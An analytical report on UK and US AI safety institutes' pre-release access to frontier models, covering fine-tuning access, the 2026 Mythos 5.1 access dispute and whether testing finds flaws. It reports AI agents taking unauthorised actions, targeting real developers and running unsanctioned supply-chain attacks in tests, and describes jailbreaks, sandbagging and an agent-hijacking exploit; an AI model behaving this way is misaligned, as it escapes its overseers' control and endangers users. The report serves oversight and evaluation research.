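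They rated reading a model's internals as a greater theft risk than altering them. The danger is greatest when testers can copy the weights. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is a good argument against handing out copies, but a much weaker one against fine-tuning through a controlled connection, where the tester sends in training examples and the weights stay on the developer's servers.

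Keeping the weights there doesn't remove every risk. Charnock and colleagues note that even output probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. A fine-tuned model may also be more dangerous than the original, so a stolen login would be more useful to an attacker. Tampering is easier to manage, because a tester working on a separate copy can't change the version customers use. The developer can delete that copy when the test ends.

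Deeper access also takes more work from the developer's engineers, who have to make an unreleased model available for training and protect each new version that testers create. This should be easier for a company that already sells fine-tuning, since it has most of the tools. Other companies would have to build them, perhaps in the same weeks as a launch.

Whether the institutes could make good use of fine-tuning depends on what they want to find out. Recovering suppressed knowledge can be cheap, as the experiment with 65 models showed, but imitating a well-funded attacker is expensive. The smallest budget OpenAI's researchers had in mind, a million dollars, would use up a tenth of CAISI's reported annual budget. AISI has much more money and could afford a few such tests, but probably not one for every model. Institutes could sensibly run the cheap tests themselves and review the developer's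 work on the expensive ones, provided they can also rerun part of it.

Staffing may limit institutes more than money does. AISI's sandbagging testers were specialists who had prepared their methods in advance, and they still misread most of the models. An institute that received activations but had no one who could interpret them would formally have deeper access but learn little more about the model.

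### When fine-tuning access matters little

Fine-tuning is least useful to testers when customers can use a model only through the developer's own service, can't fine-tune it there, and are unlikely to obtain the weights. Ordinary users couldn't fine-tune the model as testers did, so the results would overstate the risk of misuse. A helpful-only version would already let testers measure ability without refusals, and they would probably do better to use a short access window to attack the safeguards. Fine-tuning could still help them check for sandbagging or estimate what an undiscovered jailbreak might achieve.

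Testers can do without fine-tuning access only if the weights stay secure for as long as the model is dangerous. If a capable government might steal the weights, testers need to know what that government could do with them, even if no customer will ever be able to fine-tune the model.

If customers can fine-tune the model, testers should at least be able to use the same service, including any checks the developer applies to training data. They can then find out whether a customer could remove the safeguards with data that looks harmless. For an open-weight model, fine-tuning is essential, because the developer can't stop attackers from doing it after release. If two of the ten models an institute tests will have open weights, fine-tuning those two before release is probably more useful than fine-tuning the other eight.

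## Who decides whether an institute gets access?

Developers decide whether to share an unreleased model with an institute, and in 2026 the US government began to influence that decision. AISI can offer useful tests, but it can't require a company to take part. The number of models it tests can therefore fall while its staff, budget and methods stay the same, as seems to have happened in September 2026.

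### Two explanations for access

Developers may keep giving institutes access because they find the tests useful. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI "highly effective" and credit its pre-deployment tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have also supplied the institutes with model versions without safeguards and published long accounts of the work, which they would have had little reason to do if they learned nothing from the tests.

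If access depended only on how useful an institute's testing was, better testers would get more models, and a government could reasonably treat the number of models supplied as a measure of quality.

The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* collected reactions from critics who see access as a favour. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He suggested that American officials could see a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than another two years "unserious".

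Both explanations may be partly right, since a company can value AISI's tests and still withhold a model when its own government asks it to. They differ most on why access would stop. Companies that share models because the tests are good would be expected to stop after a failure at the institute, such as a leak or a run of useless reports, while access given as a favour can stop for reasons unrelated to the institute.

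### What happened in autumn 2026

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 for general sale and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic wrote in *Made with Fable 5.1* that only "a set of US organizations" could use Mythos 5.1 for the time being, and that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad.

The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to AISI before the launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among US companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described a fear that only Washington would get to review frontier models.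 Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision.

AISI could still use Fable 5.1 as a customer once it was on sale, but this was a poor substitute. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 passes several kinds of sensitive request, including requests for software exploits, to the company's Opus models, so a tester who asked Fable 5.1 for an exploit would have been testing a different model.

Two days after the Mythos 5.1 launch, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had tested beforehand. The Cabinet Office pointed to that test when ITPro asked about Mythos 5.1. AISI had the same staff and methods for both models, so the quality of its work is unlikely to explain the different outcomes.

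Over the summer, AISI had reported that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during its tests. Nothing indicates that Anthropic withheld its next model in response, and OpenAI shared Astra even though one of its models featured in the same findings. Still, an institute that depends on developers' goodwill has a reason to be careful about what it publishes. If a developer responded to a frank report by withholding a model, AISI's count would fall because it had done its job well.

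On 24 September, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. An official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The White House also wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*).

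*Politico* cited unnamed sources for this second episode, but a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, Stan wrote. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director by then, also acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic declined to comment to *Politico*, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

It is less clear whether the White House also caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that it did, but *Politico* reported the request more than three weeks after the launch, and no public source dates the request. The American official's description of US-first review as an existing policy supports Butcher's account, as does the mention of coordination with the US government in Anthropic's launch announcement. However, OpenAI gave AISI access to Astra in the same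 week. US officials may have finished with Astra in time for AISI to test it, or OpenAI may not have received the same request. Anthropic could also have decided on its own to withhold Mythos 5.1.

On 11 October, *The Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. According to Butcher, the newspaper credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister. On this account, the minister recovered the access, not the testers, though AISI's reputation may have helped him make the case.

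Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that AISI regained access after 17 days. That is exactly the time between the *Politico* and *Telegraph* reports, so it probably reflects when newspapers found out rather than how long the restriction lasted. Counting from the Mythos 5.1 launch gives 40 days. "Regained" may also be too strong, because American developers were allowed to share their models but still not required to. *The Straits Times* wrote that they could now give Britain early access without running afoul of the administration.

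### How a count can fall while an institute improves

The number of models an institute tests before release is the product of three things:

*models tested = models released × share offered to the institute × share of those offered that it tests*

Developers control the first, and developers and governments between them control the second. Only the third depends directly on the institute, although good work may raise the second over time. Suppose an institute has the following year:

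| | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|
| Models released | 10 | 10 |
| Models offered to the institute | 8 | 3 |
| Models tested before release | 6 | 3 |
| Share of offered models tested | 75% | 100% |

The count halved, even though the institute went from testing three-quarters of the models it was offered to testing all of them. A minister who saw only the count might cut the institute's budget. The count could equally rise while the institute's standards slipped, if companies keen to mention government testing at their launches sent it more models.

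The last row is also an imperfect measure of performance. An institute can more easily test every model it is offered when it is offered fewer, and companies might withhold the models that are hardest to assess. But the measure separates the institute's work from decisions made by AI companies and the US government. Outsiders can't calculate it for AISI or CAISI because neither publishes the number of models it was offered.

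### What companies promised at Bletchley Park

People have argued about what companies owe AISI since the institute was founded. In November 2023, governments and developers met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI safety summit and agreed on a plan for testing new models. Many people believed afterward that the leading companies had promised to let AISI test their models before release.

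In spring 2024, *Politico* reported, citing four people close to the matter, that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without having given AISI access. Anthropic had not yet allowed pre-release tests either, though it was discussing with the institute how to run them. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told *Politico* that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said companies couldn't jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's principal relationship was with the American institute.

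The companies probably never made the commitment that critics accused them of breaking. The summit plan contains no promise by a named company to submit its future models to AISI. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had described the agreement loosely enough to suggest one, and he had an obvious interest in making his summit sound successful. People working in AI policy, including some at AISI, also seem to have believed that a commitment existed. Companies may have given private assurances that were never published. If they gave none, they would have had to contradict the prime minister to correct the story.

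Secrecy made the dispute harder to settle. At least one developer was cooperating by then, but AISI had not named it, so critics couldn't tell which developers to blame. A company already sharing models couldn't easily defend itself without discussing an unreleased product.

Jones and ITPro both described Mythos 5.1 as the first model Anthropic had released without involving AISI beforehand. If *Politico*'s 2024 report was right, Anthropic had already released its March 2024 Claude models without AISI testing them first, so Mythos 5.1 could only have been the first since Anthropic and AISI began working together.

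The problem Clegg described has grown since. Each additional government that wants access to a model before launch adds work for the developer, and if an American company deals with only one government, it will probably choose the US government.

### How the American arrangements changed

In the US, access began with contracts between developers and CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. A spokesperson confirmed that the two older partnerships were continuing under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Axios also noted that the 2026 agreements were announced one day after reports that the administration was considering executive action, including pre-clearance of new models, so it is hard to know how voluntary they felt. A company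 that expects compulsory tests has a good reason to volunteer first, since it may get better terms.

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026. It promised a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government up to 30 days before a broader release and ruled out turning that process into a licensing regime, according to the press article *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. Ten days later, the government used export controls to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, then lifted the restrictions in under three weeks, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

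In late June, the White House asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its new models. OpenAI executives said the voluntary framework promised in the order did not exist yet. By July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The process was formally voluntary, but companies had just seen the government act against one of them.

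RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the pressures on developers to cooperate with the US government. Cooperating early can bring commercial advantages, including in winning government contracts. Refusing can harm them, particularly Anthropic, which the government had designated a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military and surveillance uses of its models. The think tank describes the June export directive as a reminder that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded".

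A high access count for CAISI is therefore weak evidence that developers admire its tests. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote that Britain's AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, and he called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 from AISI a "worrying precedent". If companies gave access mainly to the most capable testers, AISI should have been the last to lose it.

TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reports that officials met technology leaders in early August to finalise the review process, which would cover only closed models. Excluding open-weight models is odd, because the developer can't recall them, so a problem found after release does more damage.

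The order also affects when Britain gets access. According to RUSI, it provides for the US government to see covered models before any other "trusted partner". Suppose a company gives the US government a model 30 days before launch, and AISI has to wait for the American review to finish. A 25-day review would leave AISI five days before launch, and a 30-day review would leave it none, even if nobody in Washington wanted to exclude it.

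### Europe and countries with less leverage

Unlike Britain, the EU has a legal power to demand access. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, its AI Office can request information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, require access for those evaluations and appoint independent experts to carry them out. RUSI contrasts this published legal basis with the classified threshold in the American order. Developers can read in advance what the EU can ask for and the rules that limit it.

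RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access, despite its legal power, because it is a regulator. A company that shows a regulator a weakness in its model may be handing over evidence for a case against itself, whereas AISI would respond with advice. The EU's code of practice suggests 20 business days for most tests but does not define the "appropriate access" it asks for.

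ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of negotiation, according to The Next Web. Anthropic had launched the model about three months earlier and had since released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have. The case shows that a large market and a strict law don't guarantee early access for every European agency. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, so the delay doesn't show that the office's legal powers failed.

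The three governments had different tools in September 2026, and different results:

| | Basis for early access | Main source of leverage | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Voluntary agreements and an executive order | The developers are American; export controls and government contracts | Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations |
| UK | Voluntary agreements | AISI's expertise; close relations with Washington | AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release, but not Mythos 5.1 |
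| EU | Negotiation, alongside legal powers | A large market; the AI Act | ENISA began testing Mythos 5 after its launch |

If AISI moved to Washington with the same people and software, it would probably receive more models. An official comparing institutes by the counts in the table would therefore be partly comparing their countries, so the table doesn't rank the quality of the testers.

Other countries have even less bargaining power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that ten countries besides Britain, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Most of them have no leading developer of their own and no market large enough for an American company to fear losing. Their institutes can work with a better-connected partner, test closed models after release, or concentrate on open-weight models.

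RUSI expects American restrictions to push more governments to use open-weight models and to build their own. It cites Latam-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in Southeast Asia and a British industry coalition that plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model. An institute in one of these countries might never test an American model before release, leaving its pre-deployment count at zero, and still be very useful to its government because it knows the models that people there use.

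Having no frontier developer can even help. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could act as an honest broker on technical questions because neither AI superpower created it. McBride's argument implies the opposite, since an American official may see the same independence as foreign interference. Preston Byrne, a lawyer who commented from the American side, suggested that Britain might get earlier access if it were not "the global leader in censorship", a reference to its regulation of online speech. He doesn't speak for the US government, but if its officials agree with him, AISI could lose access to models over a policy it has no part in.

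### Should access be compulsory?

The British government has defended the voluntary system without promising to keep it. Narayan told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that legislation could eventually be part of its approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). He also pointed out that AISI already had early access to recent "core" frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. The argument was that a law would force companies to do what they were already doing. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 less than two months later.

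The case for a law became easier to make after that. A legal duty would stop one company from gaining a few weeks on its rivals by skipping the tests. It would also end AISI's awkward need to stay on good terms with the companies whose products it examines. Newton-Rex wants governments to make independent testing mandatory for this reason.

A law would also make the figures more comparable, because it would have to define which models it covers, when a release takes place and how long testers get beforehand. An institute could use those definitions in its public count. Writing them would be difficult. eWeek asks whether a duty should cover only the base model or also an agent that has tools, passwords and network access. The answer could change which products need testing and how many tests each one needs.

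But the count would then be a much weaker measure of trust. Suppose Britain required developers to give AISI every frontier model 20 working days before its British release. If companies obeyed, coverage would be 100% every year, whatever they thought of AISI's work. The number of models tested would rise and fall with the number launched. Evidence of trust would have to come from what developers offered beyond the legal minimum, such as a version without safeguards or permission to fine-tune.

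Developers might also offer less. Much of AISI's best access has depended on engineers at the companies explaining their filters, switching off protections and answering questions. A law can require a company to supply a model by a certain date, but it's much harder to require its engineers to be helpful. The AI Office's experience suggests that companies become more guarded when the tester can punish them. Britain could reduce this problem by keeping AISI separate from the body that enforces the duty, though companies would still worry about what AISI told the enforcer.

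The size of Britain's market is another difficulty. A developer that disliked the duty could launch late in Britain or leave the market, and British customers might well suffer more than the company. The EU can take that risk more easily.

The biggest weakness of a British statute is that it can't overrule the American government. If Britain had required Anthropic to supply the two models covered by the June 2026 export directive, the company would have had to break one country's rules. It would almost certainly have obeyed Washington, because its headquarters, staff and servers are largely in the US. A statute would work best against a company that simply didn't want to take part. It would have done little about the White House request of September 2026, the clearest known case of a government interfering with AISI's access.

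Governments could also agree on common terms without making access compulsory. RUSI argues that developers are easier to pressure when each negotiates alone, and that a shared standard would help them resist. A company could tell the White House that it had promised the same 20 days to every recognised institute. The White House might insist anyway, but it would be asking the company to break a public commitment, not just change a private plan.

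British politicians were pursuing several AI measures by October 2026, but compulsory model access was not among them. Narayan was preparing a speech when news of the American reversal broke, warning that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. He planned to tighten the rules on how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches, according to Butcher, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had pledged to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek international safety standards. The Labour MP Alex Sobel had proposed a private member's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and require the government to monitor possible precursors, Jones reported. AISI still needed the developer's consent to get access to the next American model, and in practice it also needed Washington not to object.

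## Does access lead to problems being found and fixed?

Sometimes it does. AISI and CAISI have found serious weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and the companies have fixed at least some of them, in one case within a day. But that fix was to a product customers were already using, and there is little public evidence on how many of these flaws the companies would have missed on their own.

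Access makes a release safer only if testers find a flaw that nobody else would have found in time, they report it while the developer can still act, and the developer fixes it. The model counts toward the institute's total even if one of these conditions isn't met.

### What the institutes found in 2025

There is good evidence that testers find flaws. By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across a wide range of forbidden requests, for every system it had tested. The answers it obtained this way were almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

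OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) gives the most detailed public account of a repair. In July 2025, CAISI began attacking ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf, and found two new security flaws. At first its staff thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the customer on websites the customer had logged into. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

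CAISI used its early access to learn how the system worked, but it found these flaws only later, by attacking the released version. The early access probably helped, but a team that started on launch day might have found the same flaws a little later.

AISI's work with OpenAI started earlier in development. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, the two teams met about once a week. AISI attacked prototype safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked them again. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change its software, change how it enforced its policies, or retrain its filters. OpenAI didn't say how many of the reports led to a fix or how many fixes it made before each launch.

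Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of the filters for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It described five kinds of weakness that they found, some before deployment and some after. It patched one and redesigned its safeguards in response to another, instead of just blocking the particular attack. It was still using a third to make improvements when it published its account. Anthropic gave no total or dates for the fixes, so outsiders can't tell whether the redesign came before or after a launch.

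Both governments rely on these company accounts, and NIST and AISI both referred readers to them for the details. Beaumont later wrote that AISI's biosecurity tests with the two companies had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities", but he did not list them or say how many the companies had fixed. The institutes and the companies had equal reason to present the work as a success, but OpenAI is unlikely to have invented a flaw that let attackers impersonate its customers.

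### Do the fixes come before release?

In April 2026, Narayan told Parliament that AISI's work leads to "tangible changes" to models before their release, making them less risky from the start. He gave no example. The public evidence supports the weaker claim that AISI's findings have led to changes, some of which developers made before deployment.

The best example is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July. According to a summary by the security company Penligent, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the attacks AISI reported and took steps against them before release, so an attacker on launch day would have needed a new method. This is an improvement, but perhaps a small one, because AISI expected further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks.

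| Tests | When testers found flaws | What the developer changed | Fixed before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, by CAISI | After release | Fixed both flaws within one business day | No |
| Biological safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, by AISI | From May 2025, before both releases | Software, enforcement and filters | Very likely some |
| Filters for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, by both | Before and after release | Patches and a redesign | Not stated |
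| GPT-5.5, by AISI | Not stated | Several updates, the last of which AISI couldn't verify | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6, by AISI | Before release | Measures against the reported attacks | Yes |

The evidence for the changes comes mostly from the developers. AISI judged that OpenAI's biological safeguards became substantially stronger during the 2025 work, but it was OpenAI that made this judgment public. AISI itself tried to check the final fix for GPT-5.5, but the configuration problem prevented it from doing so.

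Narayan's claim may also be too narrow. Fixing a weakness in a filter can protect every later model that uses the filter, even if testers found the weakness after a launch. OpenAI wrote that ongoing work with the institutes can yield more than one-off tests before deployment do. If so, a count of pre-release tests leaves out some of the institutes' most productive work.

The publication date of a finding doesn't reliably show when the developer heard about it. On 28 September 2026, more than three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI reported that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI may have told OpenAI before the release or only afterwards. Behaviour that a model learned in training is also usually harder to fix than a gap in a filter.

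### Mythos Preview and advice to the public

Some findings are useful even though the developer has nothing to patch. In April 2026, AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which measured how well Anthropic's new model could hack. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

AISI also tested the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether it would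 succeed against well-defended ones.

The owners of those networks were the ones who could act on this. AISI advised them to install security updates, control who has access to their systems and keep thorough logs, and it pointed them to a scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that the government had worked with the centre to advise companies and regulators because of the risks, particularly from Mythos.

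This is good evidence that testing informed the government, but much weaker evidence that it made anyone safer. The advice was standard good practice, and neither AISI nor the minister said how many organisations had followed it. The test may have helped mainly by making the advice more urgent. AISI did need Anthropic's permission to run the test, because Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale.

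One of the results soon went out of date. Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the model got stuck on the ordinary computer systems in the simulation. A newer version of the model completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

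### The withdrawal of June 2026

Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, the public form of Mythos 5, even though AISI had just found a weakness in its cyber safeguards. AISI had received early checkpoints of Mythos 5 and the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. In a statement in Anthropic's system card, AISI said its testers had needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about hacking.

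After about two more days, AISI's testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete one. AISI described these as interim results from a "compressed testing window", and its tests were still running when Anthropic released the model on 9 June. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), acknowledged that AISI had "made progress" towards a universal jailbreak.

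On 12 June, the US government barred foreigners from using both models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

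Anthropic argued that this was routine defensive work. It tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. The government lifted its controls on 30 June.

The House of Lords debated the case on 16 June, while both models were offline (*Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*). The minister said that AISI had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access before release and had used it to identify risks in advance. A peer objected that AISI had found ways around the safeguards and that Anthropic had released the model regardless, and wanted AISI to have the power to delay a launch. Both were right about what happened before the launch, since AISI found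 a weakness and its finding did not stop the release.

The withdrawal is poor evidence that AISI tested badly. AISI found a weakness within hours, but it was testing the final version of the safeguards, so Anthropic would probably have had to delay the launch to fix it.

It is also unclear whether the institutes missed the Amazon technique, because Anthropic did not say whether any tester had come across it before launch. A tester might have seen the same behaviour and ignored it, since Anthropic had not designed the safeguards to block every search for software vulnerabilities, which defenders carry out every day.

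The withdrawal of Fable 5 does not establish that the model was dangerous. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the concern. RUSI described the dispute as being over a "perceived security flaw". Most of the evidence that the flaw was minor comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in resuming sales. Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own specialists had a high opinion of the safeguards that had worried other officials.

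The case does show that a government can help test a model and still object to its release. Anthropic said the US government had helped test the model before launch, but there was no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be before officials would step in. Later that month, the commerce secretary wanted to be sure that every relevant part of government had tested and approved GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Under that approach, officials could hold back a model over a test result, but companies still wouldn't know what result they needed.

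### Why the number of flaws is ambiguous

If an institute reported the number of flaws it finds instead of the number of models it tests, the count would depend on how many flaws each model has as well as on how good the testers are. Testers would report 10 flaws whether they found half of one model's 20 or a tenth of another's 100. AISI found that one developer's model took about ten times as long to jailbreak as another's, mostly because the developer had put more effort into its defences. An institute could therefore raise its count by choosing models with weak safeguards.

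Counts of vulnerabilities can also use different units. In the same review that mentions dozens of vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, Beaumont says another exercise, run with the company Gray Swan, found 62,000. The larger figure presumably counts successful attacks, many of which could exploit the same weakness.

Flaws also differ in severity. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that runs from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, regardless of the other three factors.

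The score can therefore change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. The Amazon technique would probably also score 0 based on Anthropic's account of it, which is a good reason for someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

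People may not agree on what counts as a jailbreak. A hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, but Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Together with the findings from AISI and Amazon, that makes at least three claimed jailbreaks in Fable 5's first week, while Anthropic counted no universal jailbreaks.

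Finding no problems is also ambiguous, because the model could be safe or the test could be shallow. Suppose 90% of models have a serious flaw, a reasonable assumption given AISI's results so far, and that a thorough test finds the flaw 80% of the time and a shallow one 10% of the time. The chance that a model has a serious flaw falls from 90% to 64% if a thorough test finds nothing, but only to 89% if a shallow test finds nothing.

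Testers can also overlook a problem that is already in their own data. After AISI discovered that Mythos 5 had targeted real software developers during a test, it searched about 40,000 transcripts of older tests for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Would someone else have found the flaws?

The tests of Fable 5 provide some of the best public evidence that AISI finds things other testers miss. Another outside tester tried single harmful questions about hacking, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model never complied. Within hours, AISI developed a technique that worked on such questions. Anthropic ran a public contest to break similar safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8. About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work, produced two narrow jailbreaks and no universal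 one.

These comparisons favour AISI for reasons other than skill. The other tester used known techniques, while AISI was free to invent one. Contestants had to complete whole tasks, and they couldn't automate their attacks through a direct connection to the model or rewind a conversation after the safeguards blocked it. AISI also warned against comparing its times on Fable 5 with those from its tests of other models.

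The testing of GPT-5.6 supports the same conclusion. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on GPUs (specialised AI chips) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, yet AISI reportedly found some in every round of testing. But OpenAI did not say how much of that search it had finished when AISI reported each attack, so it might have found some of them before launch without AISI.

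Comparing models that AISI tested with models it didn't could easily mislead readers into thinking that models do better without AISI. AISI tested Fable 5, which went offline three days after its launch. AISI reportedly had no early access to Mythos 5.1, the restricted version of Fable 5.1, and Anthropic found no evidence of a critical jailbreak in Fable 5.1. But the later model came after months of work on the safeguards, some of it in response to outside testers, and one fewer expert team had the chance to break those safeguards before launch.

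In a better comparison, the developer and its other testers would list every flaw they had found before reading AISI's report. Any flaw that only AISI reported would be one the others had not yet found. OpenAI's 2025 account mentions more than 5,000 hours of other tests of its biological safeguards, but not whether those testers had also found the flaws that AISI reported.

The overlap between the lists would also give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain:

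*estimated total = flaws on the developer's list × flaws on AISI's list ÷ flaws on both*

Suppose the developer finds 20 flaws and AISI finds 12, including 6 that the developer also found. AISI has then found 6 flaws that the developer missed. It also found 30% of the flaws the developer found (6 of 20). If it found the same share of all the flaws, there are 40 in total. The two teams together have found 26, so about 14 remain undiscovered. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams are likely to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones.

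Sealed lists can't show whether the developer would have found AISI's 6 flaws a week later, before any attacker did. A trial using a series of small safeguard updates could help answer this. The developer would randomly choose which updates AISI tested before release and which it tested afterwards. A separate team would attack every update on its release day, spending the same number of hours on each. If that team found fewer severe flaws in the updates AISI had tested first, AISI's work would be the likely reason. Such a trial would be hard to justify for a major release because it could mean skipping a useful test, and there are too few major releases in a year to give a reliable result.

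To find out how much a report of no flaws shows, a developer could secretly weaken some of the safeguards on a test copy and count how many of the changes AISI noticed. A later report of no flaws would be fairly reassuring if AISI had found nine out of ten changes, but would mean very little if it had found two. Customers would never use the weakened copy, and the developer could run the exercise during an ordinary access window, though it would take time away from testing the real model.

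## What record would expose shallow or late testing?

A useful record would have an entry for every relevant release, including those an institute never tested. Each entry would give the test dates, the model version, what access the testers had and what the developer changed afterwards. Neither AISI nor CAISI publishes anything like this. The lack of such a record would matter more if a government started rewarding its institute for the number of models it tests, because the institute could raise that number without testing any better.

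### When the count becomes a target

Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing in 1975 about attempts to control the money supply, he observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to steer the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

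In a well-documented case from the early 2000s, the government wanted English ambulance services to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. In a 2006 study of such targets, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described how some services had "corrected" slower times to bring them under the limit. Ambulances probably did get faster, but nobody could tell how much from the reported times.

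An AI institute with 100 days of testing time could run twenty 5-day tests or five 20-day tests. If its budget depends on the number of tests, it has a reason to run the short ones. It also has a reason to pick minor updates, since its tests already work on the previous version, and to be lenient with developers, because a company that withdraws access lowers next year's count.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that rules on independence can't stop a private evaluator's hope of future access from influencing a current test. In his invented example, an evaluator fears that unless his report is glowing, he will lose his chance of a job at the company and any invitation to test its next model. It helps that a government institute doesn't need the company's money, but it still needs access to the company's models.

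All of this is prediction, and there is no public evidence that AISI or CAISI has shortened a test, chosen an easy model or softened a report to improve its figures. Their access windows have been short, but developers' launch schedules are enough to explain that. Neither government has published a target for the number of models tested.

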